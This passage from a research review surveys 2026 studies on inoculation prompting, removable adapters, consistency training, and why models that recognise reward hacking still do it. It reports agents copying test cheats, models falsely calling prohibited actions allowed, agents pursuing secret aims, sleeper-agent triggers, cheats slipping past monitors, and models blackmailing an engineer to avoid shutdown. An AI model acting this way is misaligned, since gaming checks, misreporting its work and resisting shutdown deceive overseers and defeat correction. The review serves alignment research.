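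But changing the prompt can't by itself explain most of the effect in the original experiments. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, and these did much worse than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their effective prompts but left out the mention of faulty code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. The meaning of the request evidently matters a lot during training, though a prompt's meaning seems to matter less for whether it revives the behaviour afterwards.

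### Showing the model what to do without the request

If every training example begins with a request for the bad behaviour, the model has no example of how to behave without that request. This is the same gap as in the corpus of a hundred tagged answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap with a small number of clean examples.

In their six test cases, almost every training answer combined something wanted with something unwanted, such as historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Deleting the bad answers would have left only 5% of the data. The researchers put the request for bad behaviour in front of the other 95% and gave the clean 5% prompts that were neutral, were unrelated or forbade the bad behaviour. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training data. They call this method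 stratified inoculation prompting.

Models trained this way misbehaved less without being prompted to than models trained with ordinary inoculation, including on kinds of prompt absent from training. They also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples accounted for part of the gain. Giving those examples different prompts accounted for more, since the method still did better when ordinary inoculation used the same examples equally often.

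Missing a bad example does more harm than mistaking a good one for bad. Misbehaviour rose substantially when the researchers put bad answers in the clean group, without the request, but barely changed when they added the request to good answers. If a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to include the request.

The second kind of mistake, a good answer after a request for bad behaviour, can be useful because it reduces the models' misbehaviour on request. As the share of these answers rose from zero to half, that misbehaviour fell roughly in proportion, which matches the arithmetic of the tagged corpus. The request therefore remains a trigger as long as some bad answers follow it in training.

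### Requests that users cannot type

An ordinary inoculation prompt is in plain English, so a user can guess it or type it by accident. Several teams have therefore replaced it with something a developer can withhold, much as a company can block a control tag.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new "quarantine" token to a 120-billion-parameter base model. To teach the model what the token meant, they trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in quarantine, for research purposes, and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, telling it in the prompt that it was in quarantine.

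In tests without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model with the same prompts but no such documents did so 49% of the time. For that model, the token was a string of ordinary characters. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%, respectively. Documents that described only other kinds of misconduct, such as deception, also helped.

This seems to conflict with Jose and Stastny's failure to inoculate a model with documents. They attribute that failure to an existing link between cheating and bad character. The quarantine token had no existing links. It was also in the prompts during the harmful training, so the model did not have to recall the documents unaided.

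Still, ordinary inoculation prompts worked better against risky advice and about equally well against broader misbehaviour. The results did not reliably hold for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt also raised misalignment, even without the token. These results are weak so far for a method that needs hundreds of millions of tokens of invented documents.

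Africa and Holmes gave a token meaning with less training. They froze the model and trained only the new token's own vectors, about 20 kilobytes, on questions such as which of two answers contains more of the quality the token names. About a thousand pairs of answers, one with the fault and one without, were enough. During fine-tuning, they used the token alone as the request and mixed in clean examples, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had. They deleted the token before release, so if a user types its name, the program splits it into ordinary tokens.

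In the cases where the test was informative, models trained with stratified inoculation on datasets of harmful advice and odd tastes gave 12% to 32% misaligned answers in response to a typed English request. With the deleted token, the rate was at most 8%. For Qwen3.6-27B trained on sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

Results on other faults were mixed. The table shows how much Qwen misbehaved when a user typed the English request or something close to it. The last row is a harassment score out of 100, and the other rows are percentages of answers.

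| Training data | Before training | No inoculation | Stratified | Deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, broad misalignment | 12.0 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Code that cheats on tests | 31.5 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 51 | 73.2 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Abusive replies | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

Hiding what a model learned in training can't remove what it could already do on request. Qwen would write abuse when asked even before training, which explains some of the failure in the last row. It doesn't explain all of it, because Gemma's harassment score started at 13 and rose to 54 with the deleted token.

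Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the bad behaviour rather than erasing it. They gave an attacker the model's weights and a program that searches for effective prompts. Compared with the same attack after stratified inoculation, this recovered nearly as much of the bad sports advice on Gemma, about half as much on OLMo, and almost none on Qwen. The token therefore gives more protection to a model that a company runs on its own servers than to one whose weights it publishes.

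### Putting the fault in removable weights

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first train this adapter only on examples of the bad behaviour, taken from a different source than the main training data. They then freeze it, leave it attached while a second adapter trains on the main data, and discard the first after training. Because the model already misbehaves with the first adapter attached, training pushes the second one less towards the bad behaviour.

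An adapter can work when no prompt can. In one test, every training answer was in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The aim was to teach the model to answer in plain French. No instruction could make the model write in a cipher it didn't know, and inoculation prompting failed to keep it from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to write plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

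The simplest adapter also left far fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompts did, but it suppressed some wanted behaviour along with the bad. More elaborate versions kept more of the wanted behaviour but left more triggers. Across nine test cases, the adapters offered the best trade-offs on average, though the margins of error were too wide to say by how much. In Africa and Holmes's comparison on sports advice, the adapter weakened the typed trigger in two of three models but erased the historical background the training was supposed to teach.

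The opposite approach is to let the model learn the bad behaviour in a part that can be removed. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAFT that does this during reinforcement learning. An automated monitor flags attempts that cheat. Penalising those attempts can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so GRAFT confines what the model learns from them to a designated set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, deleting these weights also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect.

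GRAFT removes the behaviour itself, so there should be no trigger to find. But the behaviour has to be separable from the skill. When Africa and Holmes used GRAFT to remove test-cheating code from Qwen, the cheating disappeared, but correct code also fell to 0.1% of answers, in runs where the training had broken down. On OLMo, 49.9% of the code was still correct, compared with 55.6% with the deleted token.

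### Training against the trigger

A developer can also keep the ordinary inoculation prompt and later train the model not to behave badly in response to it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) start with an inoculated model and collect its answers to questions without the prompt. Then they put the prompt back and train the model to give those same answers, so that good replies follow the words that had set off the bad behaviour.

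They tried this on two Qwen models and a Llama model, each trained on harmful data. Misalignment under the restored prompt fell to nearly zero, and it stayed nearly zero without the prompt. Paraphrases and more indirect cues also stopped triggering misalignment. This is the most direct fix for the fault Dubiński and colleagues found, and it needs no new tokens or adapters in the earlier training.

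Each check used only 40 answers, though, five to each of eight questions, so a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would have a one in eight chance of giving no bad answers. The repair also starts from a trigger that the developer wrote and therefore knows. A developer would have to suspect a cue that nobody wrote, like the one in the fish recipes, before training against it.

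## When a model can name the fault and still commits it

Slocum and colleagues' model could tell that its training documents were false, yet it still came to believe the plausible claims in them. Similarly, in several experiments from 2026, models identified cheating when asked about it but still cheated. Many of these experiments used agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor.

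### Copying a rejected cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, but those that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

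Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents found these cheats in a file they could open, and the models' weights never changed. The results therefore show how a model responds to a labelled example while working, not what it would learn from training on one.

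Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when the label was "accepted", and most still copied it when the label was "rejected". The table shows how other single changes affected the share of agents that cheated.

| Change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Removing the statement that passing code counts as accepted | 96% | 81% |
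| Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Adding a note that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Adding an honest agent's note to the record | 96% | 93% |
| Adding an honest agent's warning to the team chat | 64% | 21% |

The line about the audit also mentioned a penalty for the teammate, but it only reduced cheating to about the starting rate in the last row, where the record had no labels and no statement about acceptance. The reversal seems to have cancelled the effect of the approval without leading the model to treat the cheat as an example of what to avoid.

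The warning in the chat, which named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, worked much better. But its effect also depended on the label. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

An experiment with an AI reviewer showed most clearly that a model can recognise a fault and still commit it. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each worker then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 workers (34%) cheated. The rejections may have helped, since 34% is far below 94%, but it is still well above the 7% of agents that cheated when working alone.

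Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that an accepted label may work as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But that can't explain why agents copied rejected cheats. The second is that agents can copy a method from the record even when the cheat was rejected. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, while the cheat was working code that passed. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no label or author, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who saw no cheat. Roger's passwords raised a similar problem in training, because the penalised examples supplied the information that the model later used.

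The influence of seeing an accepted cheat mostly stayed within one conversation. Of agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set.

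Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates for other models may not apply to ordinary work, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### Why some models don't copy

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found large differences between models in a similar experiment. They used reinforcement learning with a flawed test program to train small open models, which learned to cheat. They then gave other models the cheating models' solutions to different problems as reference code.

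With ten solutions from one cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. With a second cheater, which used another method, Opus 4.7 cheated in 19% of solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15%. The researchers suggest that models copied the first method more because it looked like ordinary test code, while the second looked unrelated to the problem. Some models may therefore not have recognised the first method as a cheat.

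A low cheating rate doesn't always mean that a model avoids cheating. Most of the open models copied almost nothing, but some may have been unable to make the cheat work. GPT-5.5 was clearly capable enough, and it almost never cheated on its first attempt. But when an honest attempt failed and it saw the error report, it cheated on 25% of those problems.

Hu and colleagues also questioned one of the models that had learned to cheat. It still identified the methods as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

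An agent can also recognise a cheat and refuse to use it, then use it later. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to write mathematical proofs and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 9% dismissed the rules outright and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One agent reasoned that the threat in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff", because it had seen others cheat without consequence. Another 24% reported the cheating, and the remaining 62% never noticed it.

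### Asking models about their own cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating that models came up with themselves. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models had to find a hidden string by breaking into simulated computer systems, within rules about what they could attack. An automated monitor found that every model sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

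AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not reliably admit the attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI says may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

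Only those last cases clearly show a model recognising a fault and still committing it. A model that calls its cheating allowed may not have recognised the fault, or it may be giving a false account of what it did. Vaid's reviewer had an easier job because it only had to judge finished code, without completing a task of its own.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with shortcuts they were free to ignore. In one task, readings from the same source, such as a device, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could raise its public score by averaging a device's known values instead of learning to predict them, but this method failed on new devices.

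Judges classified 57% of final solutions across all tasks as reward hacking. In the runs that both judges classified this way, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut 88% to 100% of the time. However, naming the shortcut was enough to count as awareness. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed awareness in 88% of its cheating runs, but in 78% of them it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy rather than a fault.

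Half of the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts. The rule lowered the cheating rate only from 60% to 54%, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it. The cheating rate was 56.3% with this instruction and 55.6% without it. Each group had only about 70 runs, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

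Hu and colleagues got better results by asking the agent after each attempt whether its code really solved the problem or bypassed the test program, then letting it submit a revision. Every model cheated less, though most still cheated sometimes. A separate model that reviewed the code and could reject it blocked most of the cheats but also some honest solutions.

### Models that rate their own harmfulness

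Models can also detect a general change in their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on models with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair each model by training it on correct answers or secure code.

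At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of their own behaviour. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Latest training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
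| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, including the originals, self-rated harm generally rose with measured harm (a rank correlation of 0.79). The models with the worst self-ratings were also the most harmful, so rating themselves as harmful did not make them behave well.

A developer who relied on the self-ratings could also have overestimated how well the repair had worked. For the trivia models, self-rated harm fell by more than three quarters, while measured harm fell by less than half. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because measured harm used the worst of ten replies to each prompt.

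The trivia models may instead have rated themselves as more harmful because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" would have been the wrong answer for the original, well-behaved model. But the insecure-code models, which had not been trained to give wrong answers, also rated themselves as more harmful than before.

Models seem much worse at predicting their behaviour in specific situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show behaviours such as lying under pressure or giving in when a user disagreed. Across nine tests, the predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but its predictions about capable AI agents in general matched its own behaviour just as well (0.28). A broad change caused by fine-tuning may be easier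 for a model to report than its behaviour in a particular situation.

### Rewarding an honest account

Developers can train models to report their faults. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that without such training, a model may keep or lose the habit of reporting largely by chance. They started with a small Qwen model that often admitted when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed, then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions.

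The 20 finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny rounding differences during training were enough to change how often a model admitted failure. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed answers roughly halved the spread in admission rates, but the models solved fewer puzzles. Feng and colleagues note that rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only if the model still makes some.

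OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, directly rewards a model for admitting misbehaviour. The model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

It is unclear from that account whether the misbehaviour itself became less common. The confession reward gives no direct reason to expect a drop, since a model can earn it either by admitting a fault or by having none to admit. But the training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could affect that answer too.

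Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, measured both admissions and behaviour in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the assistant answered a factual question wrongly and then admitted it when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so. They trained the model on the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so the data resembled the corpus with the tag BAD after each bad answer. That format teaches a model to recognise bad answers but not to avoid giving them.

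The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an aim it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden aim. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed to a hidden aim when it had none. On a combined measure of missed aims and false confessions, where 1 is perfect, fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to 0.98.

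The fine-tuned model learned to confess its hidden aims but still carried them out about as often as before. Confessing was easier than admitting an unknown flaw would be, because each aim was written in the model's prompt.

### Learning to judge mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, training a model only to judge answers can make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen models solve problems and checked the answers with a program. They then trained each model to say whether its own answers were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and rewarded it only for judging them correctly.

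The table compares these models with others that received the usual reward for solving problems. It shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Training to solve improved judgement less reliably. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

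Mathematics may be a special case. Checking an answer often requires working out the solution, so practice at judging is also practice at solving. Judging whether code cheats doesn't overlap with solving in this way. Vaid's reviewer was also already very good at identifying cheats, so more practice at that task would have taught it little.

### Training on a model's own review

To turn recognition into avoidance, a developer can use a model's verdicts on its own answers as training labels. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried this while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on code hacking, a task known to cause emergent misalignment. The method adds four steps to ordinary fine-tuning:

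1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the model judges whether the answer is ethical.
3. If it isn't, the model writes an ethical alternative.
4. The two answers become a pair for DPO, with the alternative as the preferred answer.

The DPO loss had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss on the code. The main version of the review tested whether an answer complied with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put avoiding harm to people first. Other versions used what Jesus or a reasonable, law-abiding person would do as the standard, with almost the same results.

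A larger Qwen model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 test questions. Over five runs, the average score was 91 with Kolář's method, 88 with inoculation prompting, 86 with Kolář's version of confession training, and 85 with no alignment method. The difference between the last two is too small to show that confessing reduced the misbehaviour.

The model learned to hack code equally well with and without the method, so the review limited the broader misbehaviour but did not teach the model to avoid the bad behaviour in its training data. The negative examples did seem to matter, because ordinary fine-tuning without the rejected answers did not produce the same effect.

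The six-point improvement is also hard to interpret. Kolář found that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers it disagreed with, even when a person would see nothing wrong. Part of the gain could therefore come from answers that suited the judge better. The judge and the tested model came from the same model family, so they may also miss the same faults. The main comparison used only one small model and 24 questions, so it is weak evidence about larger models or other kinds of misbehaviour.

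Penalising the faults that a detector finds can leave the ones it misses in place. Kolář also tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger. The review detected the misbehaviour only once the trigger had set it off, and the training then corrected it. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have had no bad answers to pair.

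## Bad examples compared with good ones and with reasons

A developer can train a model on examples of good conduct, or on explanations of why some conduct is better, instead of labelling faults. In experiments from 2026, documents about well-behaved AIs often changed a model more than documents about badly behaved ones, and training on replies with careful ethical reasoning worked better than training on plain refusals. These gains were much smaller when later training favoured the opposite behaviour.

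### Documents about AIs facing dilemmas

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model got ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed documents about AI, about 9% of the web text. For two more, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a dilemma. For example, an AI that checks code finds a security flaw, but reporting it would trigger an audit of its own work. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

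The test had 4,174 questions, each with a dilemma and two possible actions, one good and one bad. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these dilemmas. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents about them. The researchers also trained versions that got the documents only in the last 50 billion tokens, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the result after all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and DPO.

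| Invented documents | Covered dilemmas | Held-out dilemmas | Covered dilemmas, after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| None, with text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad conduct, last 50 billion tokens | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Bad conduct, extra billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
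| Good conduct, last 50 billion tokens | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Good conduct, extra billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

In the main comparison, where the documents were spread through the whole of training, the good ones cut bad choices on the held-out dilemmas by 34 points, while the bad ones had almost no effect. When the documents came late, making up half of the extra billion tokens, the bad ones raised bad choices on the same dilemmas by 28 points and the good ones cut them by 39. So a developer can't assume that bad examples are harmless because they did little when spread through training.

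After fine-tuning and DPO, the model that had seen bad conduct throughout chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in later training, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text. But this model had already begun to improve before fine-tuning, while it was still training on bad documents, and the researchers can't clearly explain why. They also trained only one model per condition, so the reversal is weak evidence that bad examples help.

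Picking one of two written options is an easier test than behaving well in a long task. Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 44.7% shows only a slight preference for good conduct. OpenAI trained larger models on some of the same documents and found no consistent difference between good and bad stories in realistic tests. On every chat test, the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. If the effect depended on the AI's conduct in the documents, the bad stories should have lowered the scores, so this result fits OpenAI's view that the documents mainly make the subject more prominent. However, the model trained on good stories did better than the one trained on bad stories on a blackmail test.

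The good documents also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had seen good conduct throughout.

### A rejected option inside a good example

The bad documents had no fixed label, so this experiment doesn't show what labelling them would have done. Some did imply a judgement. One, written as a safety paper, describes an AI that reports unsafe code as safe in order to avoid an audit. It treats this as deception and discusses how to prevent it. A reader would see the AI's conduct as a failure, but a model could still learn that AIs tend to act this way.

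The good documents were closer to labelled negative examples than their name suggests. The researchers had asked for an explanation of why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other action. In the good version of the code-checking story, the AI could keep quiet about the flaw, but the document describes this as a form of deception and the AI reports the flaw, so its decision labels the bad action as wrong.

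Documents that present the bad action only as an option and then reject it work well with the ordinary training loss, because training makes the rejection more likely. When Enkhbayar instead put a warning above insecure code, training still made the insecure code more likely.

It may also explain why adding good documents worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered text contained few AIs in serious dilemmas of any kind. Once the good documents were in the training data, filtering out other text about AI made no clear difference after fine-tuning and DPO.

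The researchers did not try documents in which the AI does the right thing without considering the wrong one, so we don't know how much it helps to include the rejected option. They did try fiction about kind and reliable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the documents about dilemmas. But much of its text was plot, and it rarely involved situations like those in the test, so the lack of dilemmas may not be the only reason it worked less well.

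### Refusals, reasons and advice

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of good example in *Teaching Claude Why*. They began the work because Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They used three tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

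The researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant never took the bad option. For a second set, they instructed the assistant to be honest, open and careful about ethics as it wrote its replies, then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it said more about its ethical duties.

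In a third set, the user faced the dilemma instead. Users asked for help with a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant avoids the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant avoids it and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
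| The same, with more transcripts | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like transcripts, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also generalised better. Training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

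Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before fine-tuning them on conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations and narrated its thoughts. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

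These stories helped, whereas Tice and colleagues' fiction had little effect. The narrated thoughts may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features the stories need, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

None of these sets consisted of labelled bad behaviour, so the study compares good examples with one another. The researchers do report one result relevant to labels, which is that putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before good replies during training reduced misbehaviour more than leaving it out. Inoculation prompting puts a similar request before bad replies. Both methods make the model behave better when the request is absent, but only the good replies teach it to behave well when somebody makes the request.

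### Why a reason might carry further than a prohibition

Suppose a transcript shows an assistant declining to blackmail an engineer over an affair to prevent its own shutdown. A model trained on it could learn not to mention affairs, not to interfere with shutdowns or not to threaten people, since all three rules fit the transcript equally well. If the assistant explains that using private information to coerce someone is wrong, the third rule becomes the most natural reading, and it also covers threatening a customer or a rival. A reason can therefore narrow the choice of rules, as a near miss does.

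The order of the text could also matter, because any reasoning a model writes before acting becomes part of the context for the action. If training makes the model likely to write "this would be coercion" in a new dilemma, it also makes a good action more likely. That could explain why training on advice to users improved the model's own conduct, since the same reasoning applies whoever has to act. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on the advice lists its options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and accepts the shutdown.

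They also propose an explanation that doesn't depend on reasons. When a situation is unlike anything in its safety training, a model may treat the prompt as the start of a story and continue it the way such stories usually go, with the AI behaving badly. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Stories about good AIs would then help by changing how the model predicts an AI will act, even if no character explained anything.

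Better replies could also explain the result. Claude wrote each reply in the advice data, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the 22% before training. The first drafts were also meant to follow the constitution and presumably contained some reasons, so the presence of reasons alone can't account for the result. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

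It would count against the idea that reasons make the difference if irrelevant explanations of the same length worked equally well, as random strings did in place of the labels "correct" and "incorrect" in mathematics. It would also count against the idea if the model behaved equally well when a program made it act without writing any reasoning first, though that would only rule out an effect through the written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues report neither test. More direct evidence against the idea would be finding no difference in behaviour between models taught the same rules with and without reasons.

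### The same rules with different reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran that comparison. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two made it easy to check that the training had worked, because the original model had no such preferences.

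One version of the constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. A third justified the other four rules by loyalty to America. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Each model was trained on documents about its constitution, then on sample answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules.

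The models learned the reasons along with the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited American interests. Yet the reasons made little difference to misconduct or honesty. On a test like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the two models whose rules weren't based on a value did somewhat worse than the original model, and the third, whose rules were based on American interests, did about the same.

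This is evidence against the idea that any reason will help, but weaker evidence against the idea that a good one will. America's lead in AI is an odd reason not to hurt someone, and it gives the model little information about which acts are harmful. An explanation based on what happens to the victim would be more useful to the model in a new case. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

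In an earlier study, from May 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining, which trains a model, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about its intended rules. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the study compared bare rules with the same rules plus the values behind them, and found that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it. That study tested finished models on a fixed set of situations, whereas Khursheed and colleagues also tested what happened when later training rewarded breaking the rules.

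### When later training rewards the opposite

In one of those tests, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, then gave them other tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned never to game an evaluation also learned to cheat. Rewarding the models for following the constitution in ordinary conversations, which made up about a quarter of the training, did not reduce the cheating.

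Some effects of the earlier training lasted. On short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding practice, the models trained on a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model. But on one coding benchmark, automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheats, apparently because the models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

Another test rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted just as well at first, so that rule did not cause the delay.

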